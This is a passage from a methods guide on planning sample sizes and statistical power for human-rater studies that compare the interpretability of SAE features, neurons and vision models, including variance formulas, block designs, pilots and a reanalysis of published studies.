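The saving depends on the correlation ρ between a feature's true scores under the two methods. The feature term is 2 × feature variance × (1 − ρ)/n. A gap with a standard deviation of 0.05 implies a correlation of about 0.94, which is plausible for two explanations that highlight the same things. If one method shows example images and the other shows a sentence, the correlation could be much lower. At a correlation of 0.5, the feature term would still be half as large as in an own-feature comparison.

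With the variances assumed here, the formula also gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the comparison of SAEExplainer with Claude, in which three annotators judged explanations of 50 shared features. The observed gap was nine answers out of 150, or 0.06, which is only a little larger than one standard error.

A rater who has worked out a neuron from A's explanation will remember it and find B's explanation of the same neuron easy. Counterbalancing avoids this by having each rater judge half of the features with A's explanations and the other half with B's. The feature and rater terms stay the same, but each rater gives half as many judgements, so the study needs twice as many raters to keep the third term from growing.

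None of this works for two dictionaries, because their features do not correspond. Van der Ben and colleagues could follow individual features when they changed the texts or the explaining model, but when they changed the kind of SAE they could compare only the distributions of scores. A researcher could pair features that point in nearly the same direction in both dictionaries, but that would leave out every feature that only one dictionary contains, and those may be the main reason one method is better.

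### Blocks of raters and features

Raters get tired, so a study in which every rater judges every feature can include only a few features. In a *block design*, the researcher divides the raters into groups and gives each group its own set of features, half from A and half from B. The variance formula still applies, but k is now the number of raters in a group instead of the total.

Suppose that 40 raters are each willing to do 40 trials, 20 for each method. All three designs below use 1,600 judgements:

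| Design | Features per method | Judgements per feature | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the same features | 20 | 40 | 0.051 | 14 points |
| Four groups of ten raters | 80 | 10 | 0.031 | 9 points |
| Every rater sees different features | 800 | 1 | 0.021 | 6 points |

The whole gain comes from the feature term, since the numbers of raters and judgements stay the same. Judd and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of responses per person, giving everyone different items always provides more power than giving everyone the same items, although many researchers assume the opposite. In their example, 30 people who give 15 responses each would cover 15 items if they all saw the same ones, or 450 if they all saw different ones. When 450 items aren't available, they recommend blocks as a compromise.

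A researcher may not be able to prepare good examples for 800 features. One judgement per feature also reveals very little about any particular feature and can't show whether two raters would agree about it. Dividing the raters into blocks of a few, with everyone in a block rating the same features, avoids both problems and still covers many features.

Balance within each block matters because a group of unusually skilled raters who get 15 features from A and five from B will raise A's average more than B's. With ten from each, this effect cancels out when the two methods are compared.

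Judd and colleagues also assume that the researcher assigns raters and features to blocks at random. If the blocks already exist, for example because each comes from a different university with its own raters and features, they are often a further random factor, and the study then needs a reasonable number of blocks.

### What adding only raters or only features can achieve

With an unlimited number of raters, the second and third terms of the formula disappear. For ten features per method, the remaining term gives the standard error of 0.067 found earlier, so such a study cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 19 points, however many raters it recruits.

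The number of raters sets a similar floor on the detectable difference. With five raters, the variance is still 2 × 0.0009/5 = 0.00036 and the standard error 0.019, even if they judge every feature in an enormous dictionary, so the study cannot reliably detect differences below about 5 points. The multiplier of 2.8 used for both floors is a little too low for such small samples, and more exact multipliers give about 20 and 7 points.

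The next table shows the smallest detectable difference, in percentage points, when every rater judges every feature once:

| Features per method | 5 raters | 20 raters | 100 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 19.4 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0 |

In a study with 20 raters and ten features, increasing the raters to 100 improves the study by about two points, while increasing the features to 50 adds the same number of judgements and improves it by more than 11 points.

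*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) describes the same limit in terms of power. In an experiment with one random factor, power approaches 100% as the sample grows. When a sample of people responds to a sample of items, adding people typically raises power only to a maximum that depends on the items, and this maximum can be low. In the running example, if A is truly better by ten points and the study has ten features per method, power is about 25% with 20 raters and 30% with 100, and no number of raters raises it above 32%.

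Judd and colleagues illustrate this for a true difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider a medium effect. With eight items, and item differences that make up 30% of the variance, their formula gives a maximum power of about 20%. With 32 items, and item differences that make up 10% of the variance, the maximum is 99%. They suspect many researchers believe that enough participants will always give enough power. They note that in one field of psychology, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

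They advise enlarging the sample that has the larger variance or the smaller size, and enlarging a sample nested within conditions before one crossed with them. In an own-feature comparison with crossed raters, the features are nested, and in the running example they also have 25 times the variance of the raters' leanings. Raters would contribute as much error as features only if the study had 25 times as many features per method as raters, or 75 features per method with three raters.

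This ratio is much less certain than the formula. With the rater-by-method standard deviation of 0.06 considered earlier, the ratio would be about 6, and five raters could not reliably detect differences below about 11 points.

### The trained dictionary as a third sample

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the *seed*, which determines the random numbers that start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on Pythia-160M and paired up their features as well as possible. Only 42% of the features had a close match in the other dictionary. For a larger SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

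Some kinds of SAE are more reproducible than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2, varying only the starting point. TopK SAEs allow a fixed number of features to be active at once. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared almost every time, and about 10% almost never did. With the older standard design, only 0.3% of features almost never reappeared.

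This matters for coherence because recurring features are easier to explain. Features that almost always reappeared were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect automated score as those that almost never did. Many unstable features responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. But Paulo and Belrose also found clear features that appeared in only one of their dictionaries, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

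Many of a dictionary's features can change between training runs without changing its average much, though. If each run drew 7,680 new features from the same population, the dictionary's true average would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.15/√7,680, or 0.0017. The seed matters when comparing methods only if some runs produce dictionaries that are better or worse overall.

Evidence on this point is limited. Chanin trained four closely related variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and scored nine checkpoints from every training run. For the automated interpretability score, 16% of the variance came from the variant, 11% from the seed and 72% from differences between checkpoints. The same variant scored best with two of the seeds, and a different one with the third. The seed's real share may well be below 11%, because each seed's average over nine checkpoints still contains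 up to a ninth of the checkpoint variance, or 8% of the total. But the variants differed so little that even a modest seed effect could change which one scored best.

Colin and colleagues checked the influence of the seed on their comparison of six vision models. They trained a second SAE for each model and counted a feature as stable if the second dictionary had a feature pointing in a roughly similar direction. Between 50% and 84% of features were stable, depending on the model. The researchers then recalculated how well people could locate each model's features in an image, using only the stable ones:

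| Model | Stable features | Median score, all features | Median score, stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 80.4% | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| ViT-S | 64.6% | 0.803 | 0.802 |
| CLIP | 50.1% | 0.797 | 0.764 |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 0.710 | 0.698 |

Only CLIP and DINOv3 changed places, and they had been 0.001 apart. The main finding still held: the two ordinary supervised models (ViT-B and ViT-S) scored higher than the other four. But some gaps changed a lot. CLIP's lead over SigLIP, for example, shrank from 0.083 to 0.021.

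This check is reassuring about the main finding, but it is not the same as repeating the study with new dictionaries, because raters never saw the features of the second SAEs. For CLIP, a new run would replace about half of the features, and nobody knows how well people would have done on the new ones.

To include the dictionary in the variance formula, let s be the number of dictionaries that the researcher trains per method, and let the *dictionary variance* be the variance of a dictionary's true average from one training run to the next. The variance of the difference then has one more term:

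2 × (dictionary variance)/s

If the true average varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each method has one dictionary, this term is 2 × 0.0004 = 0.0008. The study then could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 8 points between the two *kinds* of SAE, even with unlimited features and raters. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the limit would be 4 points. The term does not apply if the conclusion is only about the two dictionaries that the raters saw. It also mostly cancels when the study compares two ways of explaining the same dictionary, because both methods then share the effects of that training run.

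A researcher can use more dictionaries without taking more of the raters' time. If the plan is to show 60 features per method, the researcher can take 20 from each of three dictionaries instead of all 60 from one, which divides the dictionary term by three. The extra dictionaries have to be trained, but this takes little compute for small SAEs. Chanin needed about three hours on a single graphics processor for each of the 12 SAEs.

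## Choosing the smallest difference that matters and estimating the variances

The variance formula gives the standard error of a planned study, and the smallest difference the study can detect is 2.8 times that standard error. To find a sample size, a researcher works backwards from the smallest difference between the methods that would matter, using estimates of the variances. Existing data or a pilot can supply these estimates. The researcher has to decide what difference matters, based on what someone will do with the result.

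### Stating the difference in raw points

A team that already uses method A might switch to method B if raters answered 5 more trials in 100 correctly, but not if they answered only 1 more. The team's smallest difference that matters is then 5 points on the coherence score. The study plan should state this difference in points, along with the task.

A 5-point difference in scores means different things in different tasks. If raters either understand a feature or guess, a score of 80% in the two-choice task means that they understood it on 60% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the rest. A score of 85% means that they understood it on 70% of trials, so a 5-point difference in scores reflects a 10-point difference in how often raters understood the feature. In an intruder test with five snippets, a guess is right only one time in five, so the same 5 points reflect a difference of only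 about 6 points.

An average gain of 5 points could also mean that every feature is 5 points clearer, or that one feature in six rises from 65% to 95% while the others stay the same. Medians would mostly miss the second kind of improvement. Colin and colleagues report medians because their scores are not normally distributed, but they also mention later automated work in which models differed mainly in their tail of very confusing units. A researcher who cares about very confusing features should plan for a difference in means, or in the share of features below some minimum score.

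A study planned to detect a difference of 10 points, as Zimmermann and colleagues planned theirs, needs about a quarter of the features and raters of a study planned to detect 5. If the budget is fixed, it is more honest to calculate the smallest difference the study can detect, and say that smaller ones might matter too, than to choose that difference as the smallest that matters.

### Why Cohen's d misleads here

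Many power calculators take a standardised effect instead of a difference in raw points. The most common is *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Psychologists often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But a study with two random factors has several standard deviations that could serve as the divisor, and some depend on the size of the study.

*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* demonstrates this with data from 1,020 people who each responded to 420 words. A string of letters flashed before each word, and people responded about 16 milliseconds faster when the string resembled the word. Averaging each person's times over 20 words gave a d of 0.19, compared with 0.39 for 80 words and 0.87 for all 420. The effect was still about 16 milliseconds, but averaging over more words reduced noise, which shrank the standard deviation.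 Dividing by the standard deviation of single responses gave a d of only 0.087.

The same happens in the running example. Suppose that A is truly better than B by 5 points:

| Standard deviation used | Its size | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Feature scores, 5 judgements per feature | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Feature scores, 30 judgements per feature | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Raters' differences between A and B, 10 features per method | 0.17 | 0.29 |
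| Raters' differences between A and B, 100 features per method | 0.07 | 0.74 |

The methods are the same in every row, but the effect ranges from very small to nearly large. Planning for a d of 0.4, a typical effect in psychology, would mean planning for a difference of 16 points in the first row, 7 in the third and 3 in the last.

Values of d from other studies are misleading for the same reason. The paper cites a review that found an average d of 0.86 for one effect in bilingual readers. A researcher can use this number for planning only if the new study shows each participant as many words as the reviewed studies did.

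Even with unlimited judgements, d depends on how much true scores vary across features. A gap of 5 points (0.05) gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation of true scores is 0.10, but 0.25 if it is 0.20. Calculators for two random factors, such as the one by Judd and colleagues, use the standard deviation of single judgements, which does not depend on the sample size. With these calculators, the researcher can choose the raw difference first and divide it by that standard deviation at the end. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.40, so a 5-point difference gives a d of 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13.

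### How large differences have been

Published differences can show whether a planned difference is realistic. Some of the largest come from comparisons between SAE features and *neurons*, the network's own units. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe neurons and SAE features from a small language model and rate how interpretable they were from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen SAE features 52.8. The gap was wider for the 30 neurons and 30 features that mattered most when the model did a particular task.

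*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared neurons with SAE features in an image model. The researchers rated 640 randomly chosen examples per layer without knowing which were neurons and which were SAE features. They also recruited 16 students with no expertise in the field, to check that their own familiarity with it had not influenced the result. Both groups rated SAE features clearly higher in every layer. Older work on word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, found an even larger gap. According to the review *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Murphy and colleagues found in 2012 that a sparse method doubled people's precision in an interpretability task compared with SVD, a standard method.

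Comparisons of one SAE with another usually find much smaller differences. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters gave similar ratings to features from three SAE designs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used language models as judges, found no significant difference between a standard SAE and one with 2.6 times fewer learned values, though a version with 73 times fewer scored clearly lower.

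| Source | Year | Comparison | Scale | Scores | Gap, as % of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, in *From superposition to sparse codes* | 2012 | Sparse word vectors, SVD | % precision | 92.3, 46.3 | 46 |
| Marks and colleagues | 2024 | SAE features, neurons (random) | 0–100 | 52.8, 32.6 | 20 |
| Marks and colleagues | 2024 | SAE features, neurons (important for verb agreement) | 0–100 | 62.3, 30.2 | 32 |
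| Marks and colleagues | 2024 | SAE features, neurons (important for identifying professions) | 0–100 | 81.5, 36.0 | 46 |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | 2025 | SAE features, neurons | No = 0, Maybe = 0.5, Yes = 1 | Features higher in all layers; plotted only | – |
| Colin and colleagues | 2026 | ViT-B, DINOv2 (best and worst of six models) | 0–100, chance = 50 | 86.0, 71.0 | 15 |
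| Colin and colleagues | 2026 | ViT-B, ViT-S (best two models) | 0–100, chance = 50 | 86.0, 80.3 | 6 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 2023 | ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 | % correct, chance = 50 | 83, 80 | 3 |
| *Jumping Ahead* | 2024 | Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs | No, Maybe, Yes | Similar; plotted only | – |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | 2026 | Standard SAE, extremely compressed SAE | 1–5, language-model judges | About 0.8 apart | 20 |

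Gaps between neurons and SAE features seem to be larger than gaps between similar methods, though only one of these neuron studies lists its scores. The 20-point gap for random features is the most relevant for planning, because the larger gaps apply only to features selected for their importance. That gap could change with other raters. Marks and colleagues recruited their raters from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they expect a random sample of people would vary more.

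The gap probably depends on the network as well. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found that testing only neurons can hide differences between image models, because some models mix unrelated concepts in their neurons more than others do. Methods other than SAEs can also beat neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, a much older way to find directions in data, were easier to interpret than neurons in the image model AlexNet.

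The percentages are only roughly comparable. If guessing scores 50% and a perfect score is 100%, a 6-point gap is 12% of the range between them. Published effects also tend to be too large, because small studies reach significance only when they happen to overestimate the difference, and significant results are more likely to be published.

Results reported as "similar" can hide real differences. *Jumping Ahead* had 135 judgements for each SAE design. If its ratings varied as much as those in the Gated SAE study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the smallest detectable difference between two designs was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, or 12% of the scale. The Gated SAE study estimated a gap of 6.5% of the scale, which *Jumping Ahead* would probably have failed to detect.

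It is therefore reasonable to design a comparison of SAE features with neurons to detect a difference of 10 or 15 points, but 5 points is more realistic for a comparison of two SAE designs. Using the 20-point gap to plan a comparison of two SAEs would be a serious mistake, because a study with 80% power to detect a difference of 20 points has only about 11% power to detect one of 5.

### What a pilot can and cannot provide

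Researchers often run a small pilot and use the observed difference to plan the main study. For example, a pilot might have ten features per method and five raters who each judge every feature once. With the variances of the running example, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. If A is truly better by 5 points, almost a third of such pilots would show a lead of 10 points or more. A main study with 80% power to detect a 10-point difference would have only 29% power to detect the true difference of 5 points.

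The problem gets worse if researchers run the main study only after an encouraging pilot. If they go ahead whenever A leads by at least 5 points, half of all pilots are followed by a main study, and A's average lead in those pilots is 13 points.

Variances are a better use of a pilot, but the spread of the feature scores isn't the feature variance. Even if all features were equally coherent, their observed scores would differ because each score averages only a few noisy judgements:

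Observed variance of feature scores = feature variance + judgement variance/k

Here k is again the number of judgements per feature, and each judgement comes from a different rater. For right-or-wrong answers, the noise in a single feature's score is easy to estimate. If p is its observed share correct, the noise variance is p(1 − p)/(k − 1). A feature with 8 correct answers out of 10 has a noise variance of 0.8 × 0.2/9, or about 0.018. The researcher averages this number over all features and subtracts it from the observed variance. On average, pilots in the running example would give these results:

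| Judgements per feature | Observed standard deviation | Observed variance | Noise to subtract | Feature variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.0500 | 0.0275 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.0363 | 0.0138 | 0.0225 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.0271 | 0.0046 | 0.0225 |

Without the subtraction, a pilot with five judgements per feature would more than double the estimate of the feature variance. The planned study would include far too many features, because the variance formula already has a separate term for judgement noise and would count the noise twice. The researcher should also calculate the observed variance within each method and average the two. Pooling the features of both methods would count the difference between the methods as feature variance.

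In the pilot by Colin and colleagues, noise between trials could explain all the observed variation in neurons' scores. They tested 80 neurons from the image model DINOv2 with ten trials each, then recalculated the average score many times from subsets of the data. When they used ten random neurons, the average had a standard deviation of 0.029, which implies that the scores of single neurons had an observed variance of about 0.0096. When they used all 80 neurons but only one trial for each, the standard deviation was 0.0376, so a single trial had a variance of about 80 × 0.0376², or 0.11. Averaging ten trials would leave a noise variance of about 0.011 per neuron, slightly more than the observed 0.0096.

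This calculation is rough and doesn't show that the neurons were all equally coherent. But they averaged 0.556, where chance is 0.5, so they may not have had much room to differ. The feature variance from this pilot would be a poor guide for a study of SAE features that people understand well.

Variance estimates from small pilots are also imprecise. With 20 features from one method and ten judgements per feature, the corrected variance in the running example would be 0.0225 with a standard error of about 0.012. One standard error either way gives a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.18. Across that range, the number of features needed to reach the same feature term varies by a factor of three. A cautious researcher plans with a value near the top of the range.

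The rater-by-method variance is even harder to estimate. If each rater judges ten features per method, judgement noise adds about 15 times as much to the variance of the raters' differences between methods as their leanings toward one method do. Each rater would have to judge about 150 features per method for the two contributions to be equal. It is usually more practical to try several plausible values, such as standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.06, and see how much the plan changes.

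Existing data can sometimes replace a pilot. Zimmermann and colleagues released more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* urges researchers to publish all their variance estimates so that others can use them to plan studies. It compares two datasets from similar experiments. The effects were very different, at 16 and 39 milliseconds, but general differences between participants made up 37% of the variance in one dataset and 35% in the other, and noise made up 56% and 62%. The share from differences between words was less consistent, at 7% and 3%. For a comparison of interpretability methods, the corresponding share is the feature variance, so a researcher who borrows it from another study should allow for a wide range.

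### When the score itself is biased

The variance formula covers only errors that average out in a larger sample. It does not cover the bias that arises in the two-choice task because raters can sometimes find the right answer without understanding the feature. Colin and colleagues give an example in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that a unit does not detect corn. A rater can then choose correctly by rejecting the candidate image with corn, without knowing what the unit detects.

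The control experiment described earlier measured how much such shortcuts help. With uninformative examples, raters scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%), so the two baselines clearly differ from chance and from each other.

The reversal of the two models' order is less certain than the bias. Subtracting the baselines from the original 83% and 80% puts ViT-B/32 ahead by 3 or 4 points, but the models tie if each gain is measured as a share of the points available above the baseline. ResNet-50 gains 23 of 40 possible points and ViT-B/32 about 26 of 46, which is 57% for both. The corrected gap also has a standard error of about 3 points if the original scores varied as much as those in the running example. There is no clear evidence that either model is better, before or after the correction.

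The difference of about 6 points between the baselines is still a serious problem for planning. If two methods were equally coherent but such shortcuts gave one a 6-point advantage, a study with 80% power to detect 6 points would report a difference 80% of the time. Adding raters or features would only bring this closer to 100%. A researcher can check for this by including uninformative trials for both methods in the pilot. If the baselines differ, the researcher can either change the task or measure the baselines precisely enough to correct for them, though the correction adds their sampling error to the comparison.

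Colin and colleagues instead had raters click where they expected a feature to appear in a new image, and scored the clicks against a heatmap of the feature's activity. This removes the shortcut, but the scores now depend on how the heatmap is computed. When they rescored the same clicks using another standard heatmap technique, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, ViT-S went from slightly ahead of DINOv3 to 3 points behind, and SigLIP went from level with DINOv2 to 7 points behind. ViT-B stayed first, but several of the smaller gaps depended on the heatmap technique, a choice unrelated to the number of raters or features.

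### Scores near the ceiling

A task can also be too easy. If most features of both methods score close to 100%, the average scores will be close even if one method is better. The feature variance also shrinks, so a pilot can make the study look very precise when the task is just too easy to reveal differences between features.

When Zimmermann and colleagues made their task harder, a unit's score on the easy version was a poor predictor of how far its score would fall. Two features that both score 100% on an easy version may therefore score very differently on a harder one. A pilot can test several difficulty levels to find one where most features score well above chance but well below 100%. The researcher then needs variance estimates from that level, because estimates from an easier or harder version may not apply.

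## Calculating how many features, raters and trials are needed

To solve the variance formula for the number of features, a researcher must first estimate the variances and choose the smallest difference that matters, a design, a number of raters and a number of judgements per feature. In the running example, suppose that 100 raters judge features from both methods, and that each feature gets one judgement from each of ten raters. Ten judgements per feature is only a starting value, since the best number depends on what features and judgements cost.

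### From a difference to a number of features

If a difference of 5 points matters, the calculation goes like this:

1. The smallest detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.05/2.8, or 0.0179. The variance of the difference can then be at most 0.000319.
2. Methods A and B contribute equally to this variance, so each may contribute 0.000159.
3. The raters' leanings use up 0.0009/100 = 0.000009, which leaves about 0.000150 for features and judgements.
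4. The score of one feature with ten judgements has a variance of 0.0225 + 0.1375/10 = 0.03625.
5. The average of n such features has a variance of 0.03625/n, which falls to the allowed 0.000150 at about 241 features per method.

As a single formula, with D for the difference, k for the judgements per feature and r for the number of raters:

n = (feature variance + judgement variance/k) / (D²/15.7 − rater-by-method variance/r)

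The 15.7 is 2 × 2.8². If the denominator is negative, as it is with five raters and a difference of 5 points, there are too few raters for any number of features to be enough.

| Difference to detect | Features per method | Judgements in total | Trials per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 58 | 1,160 | 12 |
| 5 points | 241 | 4,820 | 48 |
| 3 points | 749 | 14,980 | 150 |

Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 takes slightly more than four times as many features, because the total allowed variance shrinks while the variance from raters' leanings stays the same. With 100 raters, their leanings account for 1% of the allowed variance for a 10-point difference but 16% for a 3-point difference.

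The required number of features depends heavily on the assumed variances. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 167 features per method if the standard deviation of true scores is 0.10, 241 if it is 0.15, and 346 if it is 0.20. Doubling the rater-by-method standard deviation to 0.06 raises the requirement from 241 to only 294 for a 5-point difference, but from 749 to about 1,700 for a 3-point difference. Raising power from 80% to 90% increases the multiplier to about 3.24 and the requirement for a 5-point difference to about 330 features per method.

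### Trials per session

The last column of the table shows whether the plan is feasible. Twelve trials are easy but a little wasteful, because each rater first has to read the instructions and practise. Forty-eight trials are reasonable for a quick task with images. 150 trials are probably too many for one session with paid online workers. Zimmermann and colleagues worried that raters given 100 or more would lose focus or become frustrated and start answering at random.

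Each rater did 40 real trials, or 55 including practice and attention checks, and received $2.79, based on a target of $15 an hour. This implies a session of about 11 minutes, or 12 seconds per trial. Raters who have to read text snippets or write explanations would complete far fewer trials in that time.

It is therefore often easier to fix the number of trials per rater and let the number of raters follow from it. Suppose that each rater does 40 trials, 20 for each method, and that raters work in blocks of ten who all judge the same 40 features. Each block then adds 20 features per method, with ten judgements for each feature. The running example would need these numbers of blocks:

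| Difference to detect | Blocks | Features per method | Raters | Judgements in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 60 | 30 | 1,200 |
| 5 points | 12 | 240 | 120 | 4,800 |
| 3 points | 34 | 680 | 340 | 13,600 |

The 10-point study needs 30 raters instead of 100. The 3-point study needs 340 raters, which is more than before, but fewer features and judgements, because the raters' leanings average out over that many people.

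### Raters who fail the checks

Some raters will fail the attention checks, and the researcher will have to exclude them. If the plan requires r usable raters and a share e will fail, the researcher has to recruit r/(1 − e) raters.

The share of data that researchers exclude varies widely. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for AI decisions about credit limits, recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, and excluded only the four who failed two attention checks. Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar website, Amazon Mechanical Turk, and rejected 43% of their 133,310 responses. A researcher who needs 120 usable raters would need to recruit 122 at the first exclusion rate and 211 at the second.

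Zimmermann and colleagues had many more rules. They admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. They then excluded anyone who got fewer than four of five very easy trials right, read the instructions for less than 15 seconds, or chose the image in the same position more than 90% of the time. They also rejected sessions shorter than 135 seconds or longer than 2,500 seconds. Nearly a fifth of the rejected responses failed only because a technical problem had let some workers take part more than once. Without those responses, the failure rate would have been about 38%.

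In a block design, a replacement should judge the same features as the excluded rater, so that every feature still has ten judgements. Exclusions can also bias a study in which each rater sees only one method. If A's features are more frustrating to judge than B's, more of A's raters may give up and fail the checks, and the rest will be unusually patient. With crossed raters, an exclusion removes the same person from both sides of the comparison.

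### The power analysis for nine vision models

Zimmermann and colleagues published each step of their calculation. They began with the pilot in their own laboratory, comparing GoogLeNet with a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deceptive changes to its input. The difference of 0.10 and the standard deviation of 0.15 gave a Cohen's d of 0.67. They also decided that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice, whether or not it was statistically significant.

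They entered these values into G*Power, a program widely used in psychology, and chose the Mann–Whitney test. This test ranks the units of both models by score and checks whether one model's units tend to rank higher. It does not require the scores to follow a bell curve. The researchers set the significance level at 1%, so that they could safely run up to five tests, and the power at 95%. G*Power calculated that they needed 86 units per model.

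A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. For a 1% level and 95% power, the multiplier is 2.58 + 1.64 = 4.22 instead of 2.8. An ordinary comparison of two averages then needs 2 × (4.22 × 0.15/0.10)², or about 80 units per model, and a rank-based test needs slightly more. With a 5% level and 80% power, fewer than 40 units per model would be enough.

The researchers then chose 30 judgements per unit, because they wanted the noise in a single unit's score to have a standard deviation of no more than 0.1. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation is 0.09 for a unit that people get right half the time and 0.07 for one they get right 80% of the time.

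Earlier experiments of this kind had given each person up to 24 trials. Zimmermann and colleagues raised this to 40 because every additional person needs time for instructions and practice. With 86 units and 30 trials per unit, they would have needed 86 × 30/40 = 64.5 raters per model, so they reduced the number of units to 84, which requires exactly 63 raters.

The researchers showed each unit with several different sets of images and had three people judge each set, so no unit's score depended on a single set. They also picked a layer of the network at random before picking a unit from it, so the average scores give each layer equal weight. Picking units directly would mostly have selected them from later layers, which usually contain more units.

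The whole project cost about $12,000, including harder versions of the task and a version with computer-generated reference images. That is about 16 cents per usable response. Raters earned only 7 cents per trial, but the total was higher because the researchers also paid the people they excluded and the website charged fees. At 16 cents per response, the 4,800 judgements for a 5-point difference in the running example would cost about $760, and the 13,600 for a 3-point difference would cost about $2,150.

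Most differences between pairs of models were not significant for either natural or computer-generated images. With the computer-generated images, though, the robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than every other model except GoogLeNet.

### What that study could detect

This plan is unusually careful. It states the difference in raw points, gives a reason for each number, and checks that one person can do the work. But the G*Power calculation accounted for chance variation only among the units. The calculation for *Explanation Navigator* assumed a medium effect and arrived at 53 participants in each of six conditions, or 318 in total. It accounted for variation among participants but not among explanations.

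Leaving the raters out of the plan for the nine models made little difference if the running example is realistic. If 126 people had each judged 20 units from both models in a pair, which also gives 30 judgements per unit, the standard error would be 0.026 and the smallest detectable difference about 7 points. The raters' leanings would account for only 2% of the variance.

The actual study, however, had 63 separate raters for each model. The pilot, in which the same people judged both models, gave no warning of how much differences in general skill might matter. The table shows what separate raters add under different assumptions about how much people vary in skill:

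| Design | Standard deviation of raters' skill | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 126 raters for both models | any | 0.026 | 7.2 points |
| 63 raters per model | 0.05 | 0.027 | 7.7 points |
| 63 raters per model | 0.10 | 0.031 | 8.8 points |

The loss is small because 63 is a fairly large number of raters. If ten raters per model each judged all 84 units three times, a standard deviation of 0.10 would raise the smallest detectable difference to at least 15 points.

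The number of comparisons was a bigger problem, because the plan allowed for five tests but nine models make 36 pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, or 0.0014, and relaxes the threshold only as tests turn out significant. At that first threshold, if skill had a standard deviation of 0.05, a true difference would have to be about 11 points for 80% power. Power to detect the 10-point difference the researchers cared about would be about 67% instead of the planned 95%.

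Mostly non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that the models are equal. If one model were truly 5 points better than another, an uncorrected test would have missed the difference more than half the time, and a test at the corrected threshold would have missed it more than 90% of the time.

A confidence interval is more informative. With a standard error of 0.027, an observed gap of 3 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 8 points. If only differences of 10 points or more matter, this supports the conclusion that there are "no practically relevant" differences, but not the stronger conclusion that a model's design makes no difference. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues more cautiously report no significant effect.

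Later work suggests that 10 points was too large a target. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had a program do the two-choice task by measuring image similarity. Its average scores very closely matched the human ranking of the nine models. They then scored every unit in 835 vision models, and the model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top.

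If human scores have a similar range, a study designed to detect a 10-point difference can only separate the best models from the worst. Most of the 835 models had scores much closer together than that, and distinguishing two of them would take hundreds of units from each.

A team that expects two methods to be about equal can plan for a narrow confidence interval instead of a significant difference. *A tutorial on tailored simulation-based sample-size planning for experimental designs* (Pargent, Koch and colleagues, 2024) explains how to choose a sample size for precision as well as power. In the running example with 100 raters and ten judgements per feature, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points requires about 336 features per method. If the observed difference is close to zero, the team can rule out a difference of much more than 3 points.

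### Simulating the study

The formula depends on simplifications. It treats the averages as normally distributed, gives both methods the same variances, and assumes that every rater does the same amount of work. A researcher who cannot accept these assumptions can have a computer invent the data for many imaginary studies, analyse each one, and count how often the analysis finds the difference. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, teach this method for the mixed-effects models that psychologists use. For a comparison of two interpretability methods, the program would look like this:

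```
choose the true difference, the variances and the sample sizes
repeat 1,000 times:
    draw true scores for A's features and for B's features
    draw each rater's general skill and leaning towards A or B
    assign features to raters as in the planned study
    for each trial:
        p = feature's true score + rater's skill + rater's leaning
        keep p between 0 and 1
        answer = correct with probability p, otherwise wrong
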